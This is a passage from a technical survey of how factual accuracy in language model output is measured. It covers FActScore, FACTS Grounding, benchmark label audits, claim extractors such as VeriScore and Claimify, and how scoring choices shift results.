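Rewriting sentences to stand on their own didn't help either, although it changed 11% to 57% of sentences, depending on the dataset. Verifiers apparently resolved pronouns such as "he" correctly without it, perhaps because the source was already about the right person. Tang and colleagues still consider the rewriting necessary when a program has to search for the source, because a query such as "he resigned in May" doesn't identify the person.

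These results are about yes-or-no verdicts on sentences. A scorer that reports the percentage of supported facts still has to split sentences into facts, and splitting also helps a reader find the error.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) judges whole answers. The benchmark has 1,719 examples, half of them kept private so that developers can't train on them. Each contains a request, an instruction to use only the supplied document, and the document itself, which has up to 32,000 tokens (about 20,000 words) and covers medicine, law, finance, retail or technology. Three models judge the answers. At the launch in December 2024, these were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, then pass each remaining answer only if the document supports all of it. The final score averages the three judges' results, which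 limits the effect of a judge's bias towards models from its own family. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the launch leaderboard with 83.6%.

That percentage counts answers, so it isn't comparable with a supported-claim percentage. The Lindal text, which scored 50% by claims, would fail here. If each of a model's answers contained 20 claims, and each claim independently had a 99% chance of being supported, only about 82% of the answers would have no unsupported claims. The first step also prevents a model from raising its score with short, evasive answers that contain nothing to check.

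### Errors in the benchmarks

Comparisons between verifiers are reliable only if the human labels they use are accurate. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples sampled from 14 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks came from an enlarged LLM-AggreFact, and the other three were SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need several documents to check) and CoverBench (complex material such as financial tables).

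Four language models, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, checked every example and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. GPT-4o mini, run with three judge prompts, then filtered out disagreements with incomplete, incoherent or unfounded explanations. Two researchers inspected each of the remaining 344 examples by hand, at about four minutes per example.

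The models turned out to be wrong in only 68 of the 344. In 117 cases, 6.7% of the full sample, the benchmark's label was wrong. Another 159, or 9.1%, were ambiguous, and Seo and colleagues sorted them by the main cause:

| Ambiguity | Share, % | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7 | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6 | A key phrase has two reasonable readings |
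| Knowledge | 20.1 | The verifier has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1 | The document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5 | |

The numerical cases involve the same rounding problem as the Lindal example. No verifier can judge them correctly until someone decides how much rounding to allow.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already used a language model to remove statements too vague to verify, about 42% of the total, and had balanced the labels.

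Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised every verifier's macro-F1 and changed the ranking. The table shows the top five of the nine ranked verifiers. MiniCheck here is a newer version with 7 billion parameters, and the two "R1" models are open models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

| Verifier | Macro-F1 before (rank) | Macro-F1 after (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
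| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

Removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind it, because MiniCheck had matched the benchmark's labels on those examples more often than the other models had.

The correction procedure may favour general language models. Seo and colleagues inspected an example only if a language model's answer differed from its label, so every correction moved a label towards a language model's answer. They left the four screening models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but other general models may give similar answers. The evidence that bad labels can reorder a leaderboard is therefore stronger than the evidence for MiniCheck's exact rank.

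Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of all but one of the 12 language models in the study. o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result overall. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and the small Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9. Seo and colleagues tried four other sets of examples on four models and got nearly the same results. Earlier comparisons, including MiniCheck's, used prompts without examples and so underestimated the language models.

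MiniCheck was still weak at reasoning, scoring about 60 on CoverBench, while o1 with examples scored above 75. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on 25,200 additional artificial claims, each requiring facts from several documents. This raised the verifier's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0 and its overall score from 81.1 to 83.8.

### Long documents and unfamiliar subjects

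A verifier should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested this on six scorers: both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck 7B, UniEval (which evaluates text by asking a model yes-or-no questions) and BARTScore (which measures the probability a model assigns to the summary given the source). The summaries covered science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, swapping in synonyms or turning statements into equivalent negations.

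None of the scorers was fully stable. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but equivalent negations lowered them, especially on the legal texts. UniEval failed on negations everywhere. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing, negation or compression.

One of the seven edits inserts a sentence copied from the source, which should raise the average score of any summary that has a poorly supported sentence, so not every change in score is a fault. Mujahid and colleagues also had no human judgements of these summaries, so their test measures the consistency of the scores and not their accuracy.

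The amount of source text given to a verifier affected its scores more than some of the edits did. For each summary sentence, the program used embeddings to find the most similar source sentences and passed them to the scorer. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side raised AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. Scores from SummaC-ZS, which works sentence by sentence, barely changed. Scores also differ widely between tools. On expert-written summaries of the stories, MiniCheck averaged between 0.11 and 0.19 and UniEval between 0.67 and 0.70. A raw score therefore means little without scores for other texts from the same tool and settings.

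The ranking of methods can also change with the subject matter. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on four collections of human-written claims about politics, biomedicine and climate. The methods included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. SANCTUARY, the competition's runner-up, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims and 0.31 on climate claims from social media. On the same climate claims, a simple classifier that counted the words in each claim, without using any evidence, reached 0.59. It had presumably learned which phrases tend to occur in false posts.

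Much of the difficulty lay in finding evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with those that human annotators had selected, the two Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, on small samples:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Political and other web claims (63), accuracy % | Climate claims (55), accuracy % |
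|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Retrieved by word matching | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Retrieved, with a second search if needed | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Selected by annotators | 87.3 | 70.9 |

The model performed worse with poor evidence than with no evidence. For a factuality scorer, some of that drop may be correct behaviour. The test counts an answer of "not enough information" as an error if the claim's label is "supported", even when the retrieved passages are irrelevant. A verifier should reject the claim in that case, whatever it learned in training, because its task is to judge whether the passages support the claim, not whether the claim is true.

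## 2023: FActScore and the percentage of supported atomic facts

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for chatbots that answer from memory, where one answer can contain dozens of facts about a subject that few people know. MiniCheck and the judges in FACTS Grounding, by contrast, start from a supplied document. FActScore follows the usual steps of extraction, search and verification, with Wikipedia as the source. Many later scorers keep its definition of the score and replace one or more of the steps.

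### The definition and its assumptions

An atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information. For an answer y and a knowledge source C,

f(y) = atomic facts in y that C supports ÷ all atomic facts in y

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that model M answers

Each fact is either supported or not. Earlier researchers sometimes gave whole sentences a third label, "partially supported", but annotators can easily disagree about what counts as partial.

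The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and their subjects vary widely in nationality, profession and fame. Wikipedia covers people well and is mostly consistent.

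There were still exceptions, such as Gerhard Fischer, whose Wikipedia article has "(inventor)" in its title. According to the article, someone else had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one, so annotators disagreed about whether he was an inventor. Wikipedia also gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. Weighting facts equally is a simplification in any biography, because the fact that Mary I was Queen of England counts no more than the name of her half-brother.

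### The human study

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They measured fame by mentions in Wikipedia or page views, whichever was higher, with levels ranging from below 100 to 100,000 or more. They then asked three systems for a biography of each person: InstructGPT (OpenAI's text-davinci-003), ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

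InstructGPT drafted the lists of atomic facts and human annotators corrected them, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other freelancers, who had fact-checking experience, then labelled each fact. They had passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour, which came to about $4 per biography. They could browse all of English Wikipedia but could not use any other source or their own knowledge.

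The labels were "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant". A fact can be irrelevant because it depends on an earlier mistake. One biography said the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a television show. Wikipedia did not support her appearance, so the further fact that it was a television show became irrelevant. A whole sentence can also be irrelevant because it is about the wrong subject, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained such sentences, often because it had copied unrelated search results, compared with about 1% for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

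| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered, % | 99.5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| Facts per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore, % | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| With refusals counted as zero, % | 42.3 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| With irrelevant facts left out, % | 49 | 65 | 85 |

The last row, calculated from the published shares of each label, shows that the official scores count irrelevant facts as unsupported. Excluding those facts would raise PerplexityAI's score the most, by about 14 points. Refusals matter most for ChatGPT, which declined to write about one in seven people.

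Two annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues did not publish a kappa, but if that tenth had the same mix of labels as the rest, kappa would be roughly 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. About 70% of the disagreements were over facts that were debatable because they were subjective, had more than one reading, or followed from the article without appearing in it. Another 21% were annotator mistakes.

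### Where the systems went wrong

All three systems did much worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could search the web. Since the sample has as many obscure people as famous ones, the overall scores are probably lower than they would be for the people users typically ask about.

Facts near the end of a biography were less reliable than those near the beginning. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. A test with one-line answers would not show this decline.

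A system that simply copied the right Wikipedia page should score 100%, so Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts to see why it scored lower. Thirteen of them each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, PerplexityAI named a baseball player pitcher of the year when he had been pitcher of the week. Another seven contradicted Wikipedia in ways that were apparent only from the whole page, such as crediting an actor with a film that was missing from the actor's filmography.

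Of the other ten, five were subjective statements, including a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman, which PerplexityAI had repeated as its own. Three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia. A sample of 30 is too small for a precise rate, but "not supported" clearly includes a good deal besides false statements.

PerplexityAI's citations were no guide to its accuracy. It gave one for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

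### Four ways to check a fact automatically

The human study cost $4 per text, so few developers could afford to repeat it for every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version that uses InstructGPT's lists of facts without human corrections. The prompt for making these lists contains worked examples, one of which splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight overlapping facts. Later researchers criticised this kind of overlap.

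FActScore compares four verifiers. The simplest gives a language model the fact followed by "True or False?", so the model has to judge from memory. The retrieval verifier first searches the person's Wikipedia page for the five passages (up to 256 tokens each) most relevant to the fact and puts them in the prompt.

Another verifier uses word probabilities. It hides each token of the fact in turn, and a separate model estimates the hidden token's probability by finding matching text in a reference collection. The fact passes if the average probability is above 0.3. The last verifier, an ensemble, accepts a fact only if both the retrieval and word-probability verifiers accept it.

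The ensemble can correct a language model's biases. For example, LLaMA accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even when given retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The word-probability verifier rejected the claim, using a passage that describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

Min and colleagues also tried the question-answering approach of metrics like QAGS. It did worse than asking the model "True or False?" in seven of eight comparisons, and by 13 to 22 points when the model was given retrieved passages. The generated questions were often too vague. To check whether Oboh is an architect, for example, the model generated a question about Oboh's job, got the answer "Vice President", and rejected the fact, although both answers were correct.

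The table gives each verifier's estimate of the system's FActScore, which can be compared with the human score in the heading. It also gives each verifier's F1 in finding unsupported facts, measured on the lists that people had corrected.

| Verifier | InstructGPT (human 42.5) | ChatGPT (human 58.3) | PerplexityAI (human 71.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every fact | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
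| Toss a coin | 50.0 / 52 | 50.0 / 45 | 50.0 / 26 |
| LLaMA 7B from memory | 49.6 / 61 | 50.5 / 52 | 36.8 / 31 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages | 56.6 / 79 | 75.4 / 62 | 71.6 / 51 |
| Word probabilities | 57.3 / 70 | 72.0 / 57 | 72.9 / 51 |
| LLaMA 7B ensemble | 41.1 / 83 | 58.7 / 71 | 61.6 / 53 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1 / 40 | 90.1 / 25 | 74.8 / 25 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 / 88 | 65.1 / 80 | 72.3 / 66 |
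| ChatGPT ensemble | 37.3 / 87 | 53.6 / 78 | 62.8 / 61 |

Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT labeled 90% of the atomic facts in its own biographies as supported. With passages from Wikipedia, it labeled 65% as supported, and its F1 more than tripled. A standard keyword search worked about as well as two neural search methods.

### What "under 2% error" means

Min and colleagues report that their automatic estimates have an error rate below 2%, meaning that a system's estimated FActScore differs from its human-annotated score by less than 2 percentage points. This error rate doesn't measure the share of individual facts that the verifier misjudges.

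The figure also depends on choosing the best verifier for each system. The LLaMA ensemble was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages was off by 0.8 for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. No single verifier stayed below two points for all three systems. Someone scoring a new model has no human score to help choose between these two verifiers, so Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well they correlate.

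Some researchers have read the figure as a measure of accuracy on single facts. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) cites it as evidence that extracting and verifying atomic facts is reliable. In that paper's own check of 30 samples, which used newer GPT models and also counted extraction mistakes, the error rate was 6.4%.

A small error in the average score is weak evidence that a method judges single facts correctly. Tossing a coin for each fact gave an average within 9 points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT, closer than LLaMA with passages. For PerplexityAI, LLaMA with passages got within 0.1 points, the smallest error in the comparison, but its F1 was only 51.

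Combining the averages with the F1 scores shows roughly how the LLaMA ensemble's errors cancelled out on ChatGPT's biographies. Of every 100 facts, ChatGPT with passages wrongly accepted about 11 and wrongly rejected about 4, around 15 mistakes in all. The LLaMA ensemble made around 24, about 12 of each kind. (These counts are approximate, because the averages give each biography equal weight and the F1 scores give each fact equal weight.)

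*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula for a judge with two possible verdicts. Applied to FActScore, it is:

expected score = (share supported × rate of accepting supported facts) + (share unsupported × rate of accepting unsupported facts)

The errors cancel only when the verifier wrongly accepts as many facts as it wrongly rejects, and that depends on the text as well as the verifier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 75% of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 75%. If only 42.5% are correct, it accepts 55.5%, which is 13 points too high. If 95% are correct, it accepts 87%, which is 8 points too low. A verifier calibrated on a weak model's output can therefore underrate a strong model.

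The mix of supported and unsupported facts can't fully explain the ensemble's results, though. From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, the human score rose by 15.8 points and the ensemble's by 17.6. Under the formula, a verifier with fixed error rates can shrink the difference between two systems but can't enlarge it, so either the verifier's error rates or the automatic extraction changed with the style of the text.

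When ChatGPT checked facts against five passages, most of its mistakes came from missing evidence. In a sample of 30 mistakes, 70% occurred because none of the passages directly supported or contradicted the fact, so a better judge would not have fixed most of the errors without more of the source. Checking the fact often required the whole page, for instance to establish that an actor was not in a film. Another 17% occurred because other passages interfered with its use of the right one, and only 3% were wrong verdicts despite the right evidence.

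Accurate verdicts on single facts can guide corrections to a text, which an accurate average cannot do. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT correct sentences from its own biographies using Wikipedia passages. Adding the human verdict on each fact raised the F1 of its corrections, measured against a human editor's, from 16.8 to 28.3 out of 100. Because the verdicts were human, the experiment shows what a near-perfect verifier would offer rather than what the automatic ones did.

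### Scoring twelve models automatically

Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score biographies of 500 other people, written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT, ten newer models and humans. Human annotators would have charged about $26,000 to score the 6,500 texts. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, well above those of the open models of early 2023. Within each model family, larger models scored higher.

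The human-written biographies scored highest, but they had an advantage because they came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and the verifier checked them against Wikipedia.

The scores from the two recommended verifiers had a correlation of 0.99 across the 13 sources of text, but they still differed by as much as 13 points. ChatGPT with passages gave GPT-4 a score of 73.1%, while the LLaMA ensemble gave it 59.9%.

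### The limits that Min and colleagues stated

FActScore doesn't penalise a model for refusing to answer or for writing little. Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, both scored around 40%. Alpaca wrote about 17 facts per biography, of which roughly 7 were supported, while Vicuna wrote about 46, of which roughly 18 were. However, Vicuna declined 9% of the prompts and Alpaca declined none.

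For this reason, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score. Only those figures show GPT-4's advantage over ChatGPT. The two models had about the same precision, but GPT-4 answered slightly more prompts and wrote an average of 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37.

Counting supported facts doesn't show whether a text omits something essential. One generated biography of Mary I described how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Even if every statement were correct, the biography would still be a poor answer. Min and colleagues left it to others to measure recall, meaning how much of the relevant information a text includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures it using their 183 prompts.

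The FActScore paper also advises against using the score for nuanced or debatable statements, for sources that often conflict, and for human writing that may be deliberately misleading. A text can deceive through emphasis or implication even if the source supports every separate fact in it.

FActScore tested other subject matter only briefly. ChatGPT answered ten requests to summarise papers on language processing, and the verifier checked the answers against a collection of such papers. The human score was 66.2% and the automatic score was 73.6%. The 7.4-point error is similar to some of the errors for biographies, but ten prompts are too few to establish how well the method transfers.

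### Repeating the measurements with open models

The original program used InstructGPT to extract facts, and the LLaMA weights it used became hard to obtain. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the program to work with any model from Hugging Face, a public repository, and tested four open models against the 2023 human data.

For extraction, Lage and Ostermann compared each model's facts with the human-corrected lists using BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. Gemma averaged 0.867, Olmo 0.864, Llama 3.1 0.813 and Qwen 0.619. Qwen's output included its reasoning as well as the facts, which lowered its score. As with any embedding measure, high similarity doesn't prove a fact is correct. They matched each generated fact to its closest human one, so leaving facts out doesn't lower a model's score.

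The four models differed more as verifiers:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of errors, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

All four ranked the systems correctly but understated the differences between them. The human scores span 29 points, while Gemma's span 18.5 and Qwen's less than 10. The formula predicts this narrowing for a verifier that makes both kinds of mistake. Qwen's estimate was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so testing it on only one system would have been misleading.

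Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo for extraction, because its training data is public and it was nearly as good as Gemma, and Gemma for verification. They then rescored the biographies that ten of the models had written in 2023. These are five of the results:

| Model scored | ChatGPT with passages, % | LLaMA ensemble, % | Olmo and Gemma, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
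| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The open version's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with each of the original sets of scores. It ranked all ten models in the same order as the version with ChatGPT as the verifier, and its ranking differed from the LLaMA ensemble's only in the order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. But its percentages were 8 to 25 points lower than those from ChatGPT with passages.

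Nobody labelled these biographies by hand, so it is unclear which level of scores is closest to the truth. Gemma's scores for ChatGPT and InstructGPT were slightly too high on the human-labelled data, so it is an unlikely cause of the lower scores. Olmo's extraction may be responsible, but Lage and Ostermann did not test the two models together against human scores.

### Later scores under the same name

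The 2023 scores describe models that developers have since replaced, and many newer results reported as FActScore are not comparable with them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) takes its biography prompts from FActScore but uses a different method, in which OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims in an answer, checks them on the web in batches of ten, and marks each as true, false or unsure. The published figure is the share of claims with errors. In the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, it was 3.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 24.2% for o3. Subtracting these figures from 100 would not give a FActScore, because the source, the extraction and the verifier are all different.

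xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes FActScore as a benchmark of 500 biography questions and reports it with lower scores as better, the reverse of the original. *It's All Training* (2026) stays closer to the definition. DeepSeek-V3 extracts the facts and compares each with the Wikipedia article on the subject of the prompt, and the score is the number of supported facts divided by the total. DeepSeek-V3 also separates contradicted facts from inconclusive ones, but both still count against the model.

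## 2024 to 2026: deciding what counts as a claim

FActScore's extraction prompt turns every statement in a text into a claim. That works for biographies, which contain little besides facts, but everyday answers also contain opinions, advice and personal remarks. If an extractor lists one of these as a claim, it counts in the score's denominator. Including the remark about the Lindal bridge's beauty, for example, lowers that score from 50% to 43%.

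### Opinions and other statements nobody can check

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 scorer, filters claims by relevance. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes SAFE's extraction as three steps. A language model first splits each sentence into claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added. It then replaces vague references in each claim, so that "his" becomes the person's name. Finally, it decides whether the claim is worth checking.

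Relevance is a poor substitute for verifiability. In an answer about the Lindal bridge, the remark about its beauty is relevant, but no source could confirm it. Song and colleagues also found that the relevance check removed claims that a source could have confirmed or refuted. The revision and relevance steps are slow and expensive. With GPT-4, they took 35 minutes for 100 claims without parallel processing, and the fixed text of the two prompts alone cost about $1.70.

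VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Its prompt defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with whatever modifiers a reader needs to identify the people, things and events in it. The statement that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1993 describes one event, so it stays one claim. A finer splitter would list the founder, year and place separately. Song and colleagues gave up on making every claim atomic because some statements lose their meaning when split. One of their examples is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement.

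VeriScore resolves pronouns during extraction with a sliding window. The prompt marks one sentence and includes up to three sentences before it and one after it. If the text answers a question, the prompt also includes the question. In other texts, the window for a long paragraph also includes the paragraph's first sentence. One model call per sentence therefore handles splitting, filtering and rewriting.

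The number of claims varies with the type of text, as it should. VeriScore extracted 2.1 claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, 0.9 from its replies to a mix of user requests, and only 0.03 from its short stories.

Song and colleagues compared the extractors by showing three raters SAFE's and VeriScore's claims for each of 120 texts, 15 from each of eight datasets. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgements, and in 19 of those the preference was slight. All three agreed on 99 of the texts, for a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77. They complained that SAFE extracted personal remarks ("My grandpa assembled a TV") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). SAFE also produced overlapping claims. For example, it turned one sentence about Longwood House into separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is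 one of the best in the world.

The margin is large, but the setup favoured VeriScore. To save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, which is its only filtering step. They also told raters to prefer the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which they had designed VeriScore to produce. Raters who compare two lists may also fail to notice content missing from both.

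### Claimify's three stages

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, an extractor that handles each sentence in three stages. Unlike earlier extractors, Claimify can drop a sentence for being unclear.

The selection stage removes content that can't be verified. One sentence in the data describes an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model deletes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure. If nothing verifiable remains, as in a travel tip about using public transport, the model discards the sentence.

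Claimify's disambiguation stage looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. For example, a list item in one answer mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi". Taniguchi may have announced the project or created it. The model has to decide whether a group of readers, given the question and the surrounding text, would agree on one reading. Here they would not, so Claimify drops the whole item, even though the date in it is clear. If the context makes one reading clear, the model rewrites the sentence to state that reading.

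The decomposition stage splits the result into claims that make sense alone. In Claimify's prompt, one example sentence yields three claims: John stresses transparent communication, John cites Project Alpha as an example of its importance, and Project Alpha aims to double customer satisfaction by the end of the year. Without the attribution to John, the first claim would be an opinion. Claimify puts words inferred from context in square brackets, which marks them as less certain than the rest.

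Claimify takes more computing than VeriScore's single prompt. It runs the selection and disambiguation stages three times each and continues only if at least two of a stage's runs succeed, so one sentence can need seven model calls.

For the evaluation, three people labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.44 in a first practice round of nine answers. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.54 on nine more. Two people labelled each of the remaining 378 answers, with an alpha of 0.72, which by the usual convention is enough for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.86 for the 82% of sentences on which both felt confident. This suggests that people who work with language models don't share a definition of a factual claim until they have practised applying one.

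Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on these answers, all using GPT-4o. One extractor, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single call.

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 12,533 | 7,475 | 24,185 | 29,036 |
| Claims that the answer entails, % | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.6 | 89.1 |
| Sentences classified correctly, % | 91.8 | 79.0 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
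| Verifiable details captured, % | 87.6 | 56.1 | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Unverifiable details left out, % | 88.8 | 96.9 | 26.2 | 19.5 |
| Claims with enough context, % | 80.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

Entailment here means the claim follows from the answer it was extracted from, whether or not any source supports it. To measure coverage, GPT-4o broke each sentence into details, labelled each detail as verifiable or not, and checked which details the claims captured. In a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, an extractor should capture both numbers and leave out "iconic".

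VeriScore mostly leaves out opinions, but it also misses 44% of the verifiable details. SAFE and DnD capture most of the details along with most of the opinions. Missing details bias the percentage of supported claims only if the source supports them more or less often than the details the extractor kept, which this experiment did not test.

Claimify has the best balance, partly because the test shares its definition of a claim. One of the paper's two authors was an annotator and settled the disagreements that remained after practice. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's selection prompt also share many examples, such as "Technological progress should be inclusive" as an unverifiable statement. The coverage results exclude sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, but these made up only about 1% of the total.

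### How much context a claim needs

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether missing context changes the verdict. Suppose a text reports that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor produces "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim makes sense on its own, but a search might find him opposing regulation in health care, and the verifier would then reject it. For each claim, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o write a version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for each version separately, and compared the verdicts.

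With Google results, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extractor. For another 8% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the short version did not support the full version. For example, the claim that someone called Miller "has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a builder when the text meant the architect of an immigration policy. Claimify's advantage in this test was only about two points, and with Bing results its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant.

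Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DNDSCORE* that a claim with added context again contains several facts, so the verifier may reject it because of a fact other than the one being checked. In one biography, the extractor produced "He began his wrestling career", which is true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. When the program rewrote the claim to stand alone, it added another wrestler's real name, and the verifier marked the claim false.

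Their method, DnDScore, gives the verifier the source, the short claim and the version with context, along with instructions to judge only the short claim. In the wrestling example, the verifier then accepted the short claim. Wanner and colleagues used several combinations of splitting and context to score the same set of biographies, which twelve models had written for the original FActScore study. The right-hand columns show the results after a further filter, Core, had removed repeated claims.

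| Extraction | What the verifier judges | Claims | Score, % | Claims after Core | Score after Core, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | Short claim | 43.5 | 33.0 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Split, then add context | Claim with context | 43.5 | 46.0 | 20.9 | 43.5 |
| Add context, then split | Resulting claim | 45.5 | 44.6 | 24.1 | 40.9 |
| Split only | Short claim, given its sentence | 43.5 | 41.5 | 24.0 | 41.4 |
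| DnD | Short claim, given the version with context | 36.0 | 51.6 | 22.4 | 51.6 |
| Add context, then split | Resulting claim, given the rewritten sentence | 45.5 | 61.5 | 24.1 | 59.2 |

Scores for the same biographies range from 33.0% to 61.5%. Much of the rise comes from resolving pronouns. For example, the claim "She has appeared in several television series" failed, but it passed when Susan Sarandon's name replaced "She". When the verifier was given DnD's claims together with their context, 16.5% of the verdicts changed from unsupported to supported and 0.5% changed the other way.

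Many of those changes are clearly corrections, but a verifier that accepted claims more readily when more words matched would produce the same pattern. As with the OpenFActScore results, there are no human labels to show which of the six percentages is closest to the truth.

### Repeated and trivial claims

The order of the steps matters because context added before splitting is also split into claims. If a program writes "the American filmmaker Quentin Tarantino" into every sentence, each sentence yields another claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. Each repetition raises the score if the claim is supported and lowers it if it is not.

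Trivial claims nearly always raise the score. Adding "The Lindal bridge is a bridge" and "Marta Oslen is a person" to the six Lindal claims would raise it from 50% (three out of six) to 63% (five out of eight).

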